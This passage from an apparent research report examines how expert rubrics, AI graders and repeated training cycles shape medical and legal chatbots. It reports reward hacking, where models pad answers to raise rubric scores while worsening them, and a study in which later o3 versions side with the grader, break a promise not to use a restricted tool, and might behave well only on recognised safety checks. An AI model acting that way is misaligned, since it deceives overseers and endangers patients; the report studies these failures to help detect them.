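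He and colleagues hid the models' verdicts from the experts who labelled remarks, to avoid anchoring them. When the experts edited guidelines that a model had already rewritten, accuracy barely changed. Anchoring could explain this, but editing was a different task and took the experts less than an hour, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. The paper is about doctors who use chatbots, but a reviewer who reads the model's verdict first is in a similar position.

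Telling experts that a label looks doubtful can bias them in the other direction. If suspicious reviewers overturn a fifth of the 400 correct labels among the 1,000 flagged, they create 80 new errors. This risk grows as the labels get better. If 95% of the labels are correct, an expert who fixes 80% of the errors but overturns 10% of the correct labels adds more than twice as many errors as they remove. Developers can reduce both biases by hiding the original label and mixing flagged pairs with random ones. Requiring two experts to agree, as some developers do for written scoring criteria, would catch more mistakes but halve the number of labels the budget covers.

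Experts who rush become more like lay raters, because they have no time to check a dose or look up a case. Brokers can encourage haste by the way they organise the work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a former journalist called Katya. The broker Mercor cancelled her first project within days. It offered her another on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because the first had ended so suddenly, and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

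Katya was not reviewing medical or legal advice, and the article doesn't measure her accuracy. Still, a doctor who fits reviews around hospital shifts could face the same pressure. Halving the time per label doubles the number of reviews, but experts correct more errors overall only if their chance of correcting each one falls by less than half. If it falls from 90% to 40%, the developer fixes fewer errors for the same money.

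Experts can also be asked to judge questions outside their specialty. A dermatologist may know little more than a careful layperson about adjusting a warfarin dose. A US civil rights attorney would have to research the British planning rules that decided the question about the coloured fence. Job advertisements and datasets often describe experts simply as doctors or lawyers, and a single reliability score doesn't show how their reliability differs between subjects. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may be reliable on some kinds of question and poor on others.

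One version of REALM gives each rater a separate score for each subject. In a simulation with three sets of general-knowledge questions and riddles, each rater was reliable on only one set. The separate scores raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%, close to the 64.8% it reached with correct labels. A developer who knows the experts' fields can simply send each question to an expert in its subject. Experts also need the "cannot judge" option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, because if a dermatologist has to guess about warfarin, the developer can't tell that label from a cardiologist's.

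## Turning expert judgement into written scoring criteria

When a doctor rejects an answer that recommends ibuprofen because it ignores the patient's warfarin, the preference label records only that the doctor preferred another answer. The reward model has to infer from many such labels whether the problem was the drug, the tone or the length. A rubric records the reason as a criterion, such as "Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin". A second doctor can check that criterion against the medical literature, and the developer can apply it to thousands of later answers that no doctor will read.

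### A rubric for chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight for half an hour and that the feeling is spreading to his left arm. He thinks it is indigestion and asks what to take.

Answer A is three sentences long. It tells him to call an ambulance now, explains that these symptoms can mean a heart attack, and tells him not to drive himself to hospital. Answer B is a friendly page about indigestion, muscle strain and anxiety, which mentions heart attacks near the end. It suggests an antacid, and an ambulance if the pain hasn't gone in an hour. A doctor might score them like this:

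| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gives that advice in the first two sentences | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains that the symptoms can mean a heart attack | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains that indigestion can feel similar | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions other possible causes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests an antacid and waiting | −8 | 0 | −8 |
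| Total | | 22 | 0 |

The score is usually an answer's total points divided by the positive points available (26 here), and negative scores count as zero. Answer A gets 85% and answer B gets 0%.

A second doctor who disagrees with these scores can point to the line they dispute, whereas preference labels would show only that the two doctors disagreed.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench applies this scheme to 5,000 health conversations with lay users or clinicians. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and HealthBench uses a language model (GPT-4.1 in the standard set-up) to check whether an answer meets each one. It also includes physician-consensus criteria for behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so even a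 good rubric leaves some noise in the score.

HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use its kind of score as the reward during training, in place of a reward model's score. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses criteria that physicians have validated for individual questions into general criteria and uses those as the reward.

An easier option is to have a strong model write answers that satisfy the rubrics, then train a smaller model to imitate them. Lyu and colleagues tried this in a pilot for ClinAlign. They set aside 2,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of the other 3,000. After training on these answers, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 41.3% to about 52% on the training conversations, but its score on the unseen ones fluctuated without lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model memorised the rubrics.

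That may be due to flaws in their 9,000 examples rather than to imitation itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model of the same size and family imitated answers from a different collection, RubricHub, and its HealthBench score rose from 26.1% to 35.1%. Training the model with rubric rewards instead raised the score only to 31.9%. But imitation also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by almost six points.

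### From 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

For the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of their 7,034 medical questions, starting from which of the two answers most of the physicians preferred.

1. GPT-5.1 reads the question, both answers and the physicians' preference, then drafts 7 to 20 criteria.
2. A physician flags wrong criteria, clarifies vague ones and adds any that are missing.
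3. A second physician audits the changes. If the two don't agree, the rubric goes back for another round.
4. GPT-5.1 puts the approved criteria into a standard format.

The two physicians agreed after one round on 75.3% of the rubrics, after two rounds on 15.4%, and after three on the remaining 9.3%.

To find recurring criteria, the researchers then worked with physicians to sort the questions by urgency, by how much important information was missing, by whether the user was a professional, and by 21 types of task. GPT-5.1 summarised similar criteria within each category, and physicians edited the results into 119 principles. One principle is to state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definite diagnosis when nobody can settle the question without examining the patient.

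These principles let a developer produce a rubric for a new question without paying a doctor. A model classifies the question, looks up the principles that apply (about 23 on average) and turns them into specific criteria. Lyu and colleagues made rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way.

Each type of rubric served as the reward for training the same four-billion-parameter model. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and the safety score comes from a separate medical test, LLMEval-Med.

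| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| Made from the 119 principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% |
| Made from the principles, with the extra questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% |

The unrevised drafts produced 16.0 points of the 17.7-point rise from 5.2% to 22.9%, and the physicians' revisions added only 1.7. Revision helped more on HealthBench as a whole, where it added 4.1 points, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the unrevised drafts. Lyu and colleagues write that physician supervision makes safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score does not support this. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to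 chance.

The drafts also reflected expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 knew which answer the physicians preferred. The experiment therefore shows that revising the drafts added little to what the physicians' preferences and GPT-5.1's knowledge had already supplied. It didn't test how well a model would do without physicians.

### Five minutes per rubric

Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for a combined 632 hours, or about $15,000. That comes to 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. Each rubric went through an average of 1.34 rounds with two physicians per round, so a physician had about two minutes to read the question, the answers and up to 20 criteria. It is unclear from the paper whether the 632 hours also cover the three preference labels for each question. If they do, each task took just under a minute.

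A doctor could notice in two minutes that the chest-pain rubric never mentions an ambulance, but would need longer to look up an unfamiliar drug interaction or work out what a well-written list of 15 criteria has left out. Approving a draft is also quicker than challenging it. The 75.3% agreement after one round may mean that GPT-5.1 wrote good drafts, or that busy physicians approved whatever looked reasonable. The second physician's audit is only a partial safeguard, because that physician also starts from the draft.

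A developer could test this by planting errors, as in the review of labels, and by deleting an essential criterion from some drafts. Physicians would be less anchored to the draft if each wrote down the two or three most important criteria before seeing it.

Some evidence suggests that experts write different rubrics when they start from scratch. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark, RubricBench, that found a persistent gap between rubrics from experts and rubrics from models. Writing from scratch is slow, however. In Shi, Liu and colleagues' *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal AI, experts spent about three hours on each example, though that included writing the question and a reference answer.

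### Scoring higher with worse answers

Graders using a rubric score only what its writers thought to include. The chest-pain rubric has no line about borrowing a friend's heart tablets, so an answer that recommended this would lose no points. Doctors can more easily list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance in a sample of rubrics from medical and other training data. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. HealthBench is better balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

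Adding up points also lets an answer make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting many minor ones. Suppose the doctor adds ten criteria to the chest-pain rubric, worth two points each, on topics such as hospital tests, diet and exercise. The positive points now total 46. Answer A still earns 22, or 48%. Answer C is long and never mentions an ambulance, but it earns 28, or 61%, by covering heart attacks, indigestion, other causes and all ten new topics.

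*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that models learn to raise their rubric scores while giving worse answers. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics from RubricHub. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on the physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%.

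The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

Limiting the length of answers during training made them 42% shorter but barely improved the consensus score, to 27.1%, so length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause. A better explanation comes from an experiment with the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

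*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised the consensus score from 26.0% to 34.9%, and the full method, which also adds conditions that void a group, reached 36.8%. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1% because an answer can still offset a failed group by satisfying others. If the first four chest-pain criteria formed a group, answer C would lose the four points it earned for mentioning a heart attack but would still beat answer A by 52% to 48%.

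Models wrote the RubricHub criteria, so doctors' rubrics might do less damage, and an AI grader produced both scores. Even so, the experiment makes ClinAlign's results harder to interpret, because ClinAlign's large gain was on the kind of HealthBench score that rose in the experiment while the answers got worse. ClinAlign's higher safety scores are reassuring, and so is its short training, which usually stopped within 20 steps. In the RubricHub experiment, the consensus score had fallen by about 20 points after 50 steps. But Lyu and colleagues did not report scores on the consensus criteria, which would have settled the question.

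### AI graders

Even when doctors write the criteria, an AI grader usually applies them. Lyu and colleagues chose their grader by comparing four models with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 judgements. The smallest model agreed with GPT-4.1 on 76.4% of judgements and the largest on 87.9%. They used the second largest, Qwen3-32B, which agreed on 87.6%. Because GPT-4.1 is also an AI grader, these figures don't measure how often the models agree with doctors.

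A model can learn to exploit its grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check the points it gained. All three rejected 39% of the newly gained points early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share they rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

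Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. For example, a lenient grader might decide that "seek help if you are worried" meets the criterion about calling an ambulance now. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores on criteria whose required content is missing from the answer.

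Using a better grader doesn't fix a poor rubric. When the three stronger models compared answers using the rubrics, they preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, judging the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues had no doctors compare the answers, so these results show only that the same AI graders' preferences changed depending on whether they used the rubrics.

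The best comparison with physicians comes from MedQADE, the German test presented in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five models answered 3,800 medical questions, and both physicians and nine AI graders marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked a core set of 200 questions. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority on that set with a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a typical physician against the majority of the other nine. The weakest AI grader had a kappa of 0.327.

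Four of the five models that marked their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. Five of six comparisons between related models showed a similar bias, of 4 to 12 points.

This bias matters most when a developer builds preference labels from several models' answers, because answers from the grader's own model family will win too often. It can also hide damage after training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the measured fall in the consensus score was smaller with a grader from the same family as the training grader than with an unrelated one.

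The AI graders also rarely declined to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI graders abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. A developer who used the grader's abstentions to decide which answers to send to a doctor would therefore send almost none.

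These results may be too favourable to AI graders, because MedQADE's questions came from students' flashcards with one gap to fill. The graders only had to mark a word or short phrase against a reference answer. It is harder to decide whether a page of advice states an emergency referral clearly enough.

### Rubrics for legal answers

Lawyers have written detailed rubrics too, but mainly for testing AI models. For PLawBench, 39 legal experts produced about 12,500 criteria for 850 questions in Chinese law. In one question, a couple who had divorced on paper but still lived together disputed a lottery win. An AI grader gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80 without the rubric and 49 with it. The answer read well and reached the right conclusion, but it left out a relevant article of the Civil Code and a step in the reasoning about a receipt.

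Shi and colleagues leave training to future work, but others have begun to adapt their PLawBench criteria for it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) includes instructions for sorting the criteria into core requirements, optional extras, penalties and conditions, so that each type can count differently towards the reward.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from court judgments. The researchers used an AI model to turn 24,406 Korean judgments into "issue trees", which form the LEGIT dataset. When a claim is made for a death under an accident policy, for example, the main issue is whether the insurer must pay. The sub-issues are whether the death was sudden, accidental and due to an external cause, and the tree includes the court's conclusion on each. An answer earns up to five points for predicting the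 court's order, up to two for covering the issues and up to three for reaching the court's conclusions on them.

Two groups of lawyers graded 44 answers with these rubrics and agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.87. The better AI graders agreed less closely with the lawyers, at 0.62 to 0.74. The grader that Lee and colleagues examined in detail was too lenient because it accepted legal concepts that were similar, but not identical, to the correct ones.

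Lee and colleagues also used the score as a reward to train a small model, which then predicted more orders correctly and reached more correct conclusions on the issues, but covered fewer issues. It had learned to leave out the difficult points, unlike the medical policies, which had learned to add material. The researchers suggest that getting a minor issue wrong harms the rest of the argument more than skipping it. But a skipped issue may be the one that the client's opponent raises in court.

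Lawyers had a more direct role in *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where they helped define what makes a good legal answer. The researchers turned this definition into scores for style, content and reasoning, then used the scores to create preference labels for training. The trained models improved in all three areas. But on five tasks about legal content, the researchers' specialist reward model averaged 66.3% at picking out good answers, while a general-purpose one averaged 68.0%.

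The style score measures how closely an answer resembles real Chinese court documents in features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length, so an invented precedent written in good legal prose would score well. The content score is supposed to penalise fabrication, but the AI grader has no reference answer to check against, so it may not detect the invented case.

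## What happens when training is repeated on unchecked feedback

Developers usually run several training cycles, and the model from each cycle writes the answers that raters judge in the next. An error that nobody corrects in one cycle can therefore become more common in the following one.

Suppose a model tells 5% of patients like the man with angina that they can stop their tablets today. Many of those patients approve, the developer trains on their ratings, and the next model gives that advice to 8%. More patients now see the agreeable answer, so the next batch of feedback contains more approvals of it. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the patients honestly report that they liked the answer and the developer trains on the feedback available. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, a loop of this kind produced harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

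The loop also changes which comparisons raters get to make. If a share p of answers contain an error and a rater compares two answers to the same question, the chance that exactly one contains the error is 2p(1 − p). That is about 10% when p is 5%, 50% when p is 50%, and 2% when p is 99%. When both answers contain the error, the preference label holds no information about it, so even a doctor who would always reject the error rarely gets to do so once nearly every answer contains it.

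### Three ways an error persists

Old labels can preserve an error after the raters have improved. Suppose lay raters prefer the agreeable answer in 62% of comparisons in each of five rounds, and doctors hired for the sixth round prefer it in only 10%. If the rounds are equally large and the developer pools them, the agreeable answer still wins 53% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. A second round of doctors' labels would bring its share down to 47%. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that labels collected on one model's biased answers increased the same bias in models that had started without the problem, and that five rounds of fresh labels reduced the bias only late and lowered quality.

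Deleting the old labels doesn't remove the error from a model that has already learned it. If the new reward model scores agreeable and cautious answers equally, training doesn't favor either, so the model keeps writing each as often as it did before. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that some learned shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, while the models' ordinary performance scores held steady or improved.

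Raters can also come to accept the error, either because the answers become more convincing or because the raters' own beliefs change. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the answers became more convincing. When the model was trained using Chatbot Arena comparisons, evaluators ended up approving 70% of its wrong answers. If a developer had used their verdicts for another cycle of training, most of the feedback on wrong answers would have been positive.

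*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies how beliefs change when people learn from a model that has learned from them. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

Qiu and colleagues model a group of people, for example 100, who all consult one AI system. Each person keeps collecting imperfect but unbiased evidence about some quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group converges on the truth if 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, and never does otherwise. In simulations just above that threshold, the group became confident in a false value every time. Two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source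 less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking counteracts convergence on false values.

They also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After new versions were released, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, though in some cases it grew over time. A narrower range of concepts is very different from a false medical belief, so this is only weak evidence that patients learn errors from a model and then reward those errors.

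### A toy model of compounding

A simple calculation shows how quickly a small advantage can build up. In the idealised solution to the training problem, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). If answers with a bad habit always earn Δ more reward than answers without it, one cycle multiplies the odds of the habit by e^(βΔ). When each cycle starts from the last model, the multiplication repeats, and after n cycles

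$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{\,n\beta\Delta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and Δ is 0.5, so that under the Bradley-Terry model raters prefer the answer with the habit 62% of the time. Each cycle then multiplies the odds that an answer has the habit by about 1.65. The table shows how common the habit becomes when it starts in 5% of answers. In the last two columns, doctors supply some of each cycle's labels and choose the answer with the habit 10% of the time.

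| Cycles | Start from the last model | Restart from the original model | Last model, 10% of labels from doctors | Last model, 40% of labels from doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 19% | 8% | 11% | 2% |
| 5 | 39% | 8% | 18% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 8% | 47% | 0.2% |

Restarting stops the compounding because every cycle multiplies the original 5% once, by the same factor. In the idealised solution, the result depends on the model from which the KL penalty measures distance, not the one where training starts. A developer who continued training the last model but kept measuring the penalty from the original would also hold the habit at 8%.

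Doctors' labels reverse the habit's growth only if they outweigh the advantage the other raters give it, which takes about 23% of the labels with these numbers. A smaller share only slows the growth, which might lead a developer to think the problem was under control. If doctors began supplying 40% of the labels after five unchecked cycles, the habit would take just over seven more cycles to fall from 39% back to 5%, while going back to the original model would achieve this at once.

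Restarting protects the model only while the advantage, Δ, stays the same. If raters grow used to the habit and Δ rises by 0.5 every cycle, Δ reaches 2.5 in the fifth cycle. A model restarted from the original then shows the habit in 39% of its answers after a single round of training, as if it had never been restarted.

This is a toy model, and its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that the habit brings the same advantage in every answer, although patients might enjoy a little flattery and dislike too much of it. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution and that no other reward discourages the habit.

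### Retraining on the answers that people choose

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves results about a similar loop. Its main example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers users four pictures and lets them enlarge a favourite. The enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset that developers can train on.

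In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with probability proportional to e^r. The next model is trained only to imitate the outputs that users picked, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. When K is very large, each round multiplies each output's probability by an amount proportional to e^r, as in the toy calculation, so t rounds give the same result as one round of RLHF with an optimisation strength β of t. With small K the effect is weaker, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K.

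Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance. This average approaches the highest value the original model could reach, and the variance shrinks to zero. In the end the model produces only the outputs users like best.

In the theorem, r stands for whatever users prefer. Convergence is therefore desirable if users have good reasons for their preferences, but the theorem applies equally to a medical model that converges on the most reassuring answer. The vanishing variance also makes such a model hard to correct, because if every answer reassures the patient, a doctor comparing two of them will have no safe one to choose.

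Mixing some real data into every round limits the drift but doesn't remove it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model then stays within a limited distance of that data, while its average reward remains above the starting level. The limit depends heavily on how much of the data is real. In the toy example, if half of each round's training data came from a fixed set of answers in which 5% had the bad habit, and the rest came from selected outputs with K very large, the habit would level off at about 11%. If only a tenth came from the fixed set, it would level off at about 76%.

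Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the theory to the case where some users choose badly on purpose, for example because a competitor pays them to. If the malicious users' preferences correlate positively with everyone else's, the average reward still rises. If they correlate negatively, the average reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, and it may oscillate or move away from its maximum. Adding real data isn't enough to restore the guarantee.

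The mathematics does not depend on the raters' motives, so if doctors' preferences define the true reward, lay raters who like reassurance can take the place of the malicious users. Doctors and lay raters probably prefer similar answers to most questions, so the model improves overall. Where they disagree, as on the warfarin question, the theory does not guarantee that more rounds of training will help.

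### Small models that exaggerate a trait

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits compound in language models. They gave small open models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then repeatedly trained them on their own answers.

The result depended on the kind of training. When each new model imitated its predecessor's answers, the trait usually stayed level or faded, since each round of copying loses some of it. In one set of 270 trials, where the models imitated free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12. When it did grow, the answers tended to become incoherent, and in one case they turned into strings of lucky emojis.

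Preference training gave different results. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), labelling the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected to simulate users who always prefer the newer version. The trait grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the last model, but it mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. In the one restarted set-up where it did grow, the growth stopped after the second cycle. This is close to what the toy model predicts.

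The models that continued from cycle to cycle also stayed fairly coherent according to an AI judge, though their sentences got shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case, because a model can become more biased while still appearing to work.

The researchers built the preference for the trait into the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users prefer a trait so consistently. They suggest sycophancy as a natural candidate for such a preference, but it was not among the four traits in their DPO tests. They measured each trait with only 12 questions. Other researchers have seen compounding without preference training. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a model's political bias intensified over repeated cycles.

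### When repeated training helps

Developers repeat training partly to limit overoptimisation, in which the learned score rises without any real improvement in the answers. Wolf and colleagues found that fresh labels on each new policy's answers reduce overoptimisation. Their study is the main evidence that repeated training does not always make errors worse.

The researchers ran four rounds of training on a 410-million-parameter policy that answered general instructions. In place of human raters, they used a seven-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model and treated as the truth. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, trained the policy to score well on the smaller model, and checked whether the gold model's scores also rose.

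In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed below zero as training pushed the policy further from its starting point. Over later rounds, the gap between the learned score and the gold score tended to narrow. If padding answers had raised the learned score, for instance, the gold model could label the padded answers as worse in the next round, and the new reward model would learn to score them lower. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

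How the researchers ran the loop mattered a great deal.

- **Labels.** Training the reward model on all rounds' labels worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a sample that kept the total constant, was still much better than a single round.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not beat simply using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.
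- **Starting point.** Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. When the researchers combined this with sampled labels, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

As a compromise, they also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

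These results depend on the gold model, which applied the same standard in every round, however persuasive the policy's answers became. A developer who relies on unchecked feedback has no such standard. The raters may share the error from the start or come to accept it later.

Fresh labels bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, but they don't make those judgments more accurate. If the gold model had preferred the ibuprofen answer, four rounds of training would have made the policy more likely to recommend ibuprofen, and the researchers would have measured this as steady progress.

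The same distinction explains why pooling labels helped here but did harm in the earlier example with five rounds of lay ratings. All of Wolf and colleagues' old labels were correct by definition, so keeping them gave the reward model more correct examples. A developer whose early labels contain a known error should correct or remove the affected comparisons before pooling.

### Habits that correct labels reinforce

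Reliable labels may not stop a model from learning a bad habit if that habit often leads to the right answer. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers.

When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, but when they were right only 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no effect on it. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it gave the model no advantage.

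The researchers explain the result with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average trait in a population. For a habit visible in the answers, the change in its average at each training step equals the covariance between the habit and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem describes the same effect over a whole round of training. In both cases, the habit spreads if it tends to occur in answers that earn more reward, whether or not it caused the reward.

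This could easily happen in medicine. Patients who suggest a diagnosis are sometimes right, especially about conditions they have had before. A model rewarded only for correct diagnoses could learn to adopt the patient's suggestion, even though every label it learned from was accurate. The arithmetic experiment suggests preventing this by including enough cases where the patient is wrong that agreeing with them brings no extra reward. The model in the experiment had only half a billion parameters, and a model that could do the sums easily would probably have gained less from following suggestions.

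### Models that learn what the grader wants

Longer training may also teach a model to pay attention to whoever or whatever scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In the study, the "grader" is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

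One late version of the model was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without it.

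| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also trended upwards, though its strength varied by test. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's leanings changed comparatively little.

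This evidence comes from one training run with automated graders, so it does not show that human raters' mistakes compound over several cycles. It does affect how a developer can check for compounding. A late version of the model that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time and would have looked trustworthy. If a medical model learned to recognise the cases its developer uses for safety checks, it could give cautious answers in those cases and agreeable answers in all others.

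### Checks between cycles

A developer can break the loop by using information that does not come from the raters or the current model. The most direct way is to keep a set of expert-labeled cases out of all training. After each cycle, doctors or lawyers judge the new model's answers to those cases without knowing which version produced them.

The set has to be large enough to reveal a small change. In the toy example, the first cycle raises the share of answers showing the habit from 5% to 8%. On 200 cases, that is a rise from about 10 bad answers to 16, which could easily be chance. On 1,000 cases, it is a rise from about 50 to 80, which is unlikely to be chance. The set also needs enough cases on the right subject, since a thousand general medical questions may include only a handful about stopping heart medicines.

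Developers should compare each version with the original model as well as with the last one. Suppose a company allows a new version to be up to five percentage points worse than its predecessor on any one measure. The habit's increases from 5% to 8% and then to 12.5% would both pass. A comparison with the original would reveal the problem in the second cycle, when the total increase reached 7.5 points.

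A fixed set of cases becomes less useful over time. If a company trains ten versions and releases the one that scores best, it is partly selecting for luck on those cases. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that the model may also recognise them. Replacing some cases every cycle, and writing them the way real patients and clients write, reduces both problems.

Real outcomes provide a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A health service could look for bleeding among patients who had asked the chatbot about painkillers, and a law firm could record whether a court accepted a filing. These outcomes are slow to arrive and have many causes. If the developer in the toy example retrained every month and learned about harm only after six months, the habit would have grown from 5% to 51% of answers by then. Some legal outcomes are quicker to check. Before each round of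 training, a program can look up every cited case in a database and flag invented precedents.

Other checks address particular reasons errors persist. Random audits of the labels, described earlier, can find errors that most raters share. Including some raters who have never used the product guards against relying only on raters who have absorbed its mistakes. For errors that the model carries forward, Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another before the developer returns to the original model. Restarting also discards useful things the model has learned, unless the new round can teach them again.

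Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted habits throughout training, not only in the final model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, likewise calls for audits of the versions saved during training, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can look identical while a grader is watching.

### Evidence from deployed systems

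None of these studies followed a medical or legal product through repeated training cycles, so they don't show whether errors have compounded in one. The failures at OpenAI and Meta don't show this either, because the GPT-4o update was a single change to a general chatbot and Meta's 15 versions of its character model were for a social product.

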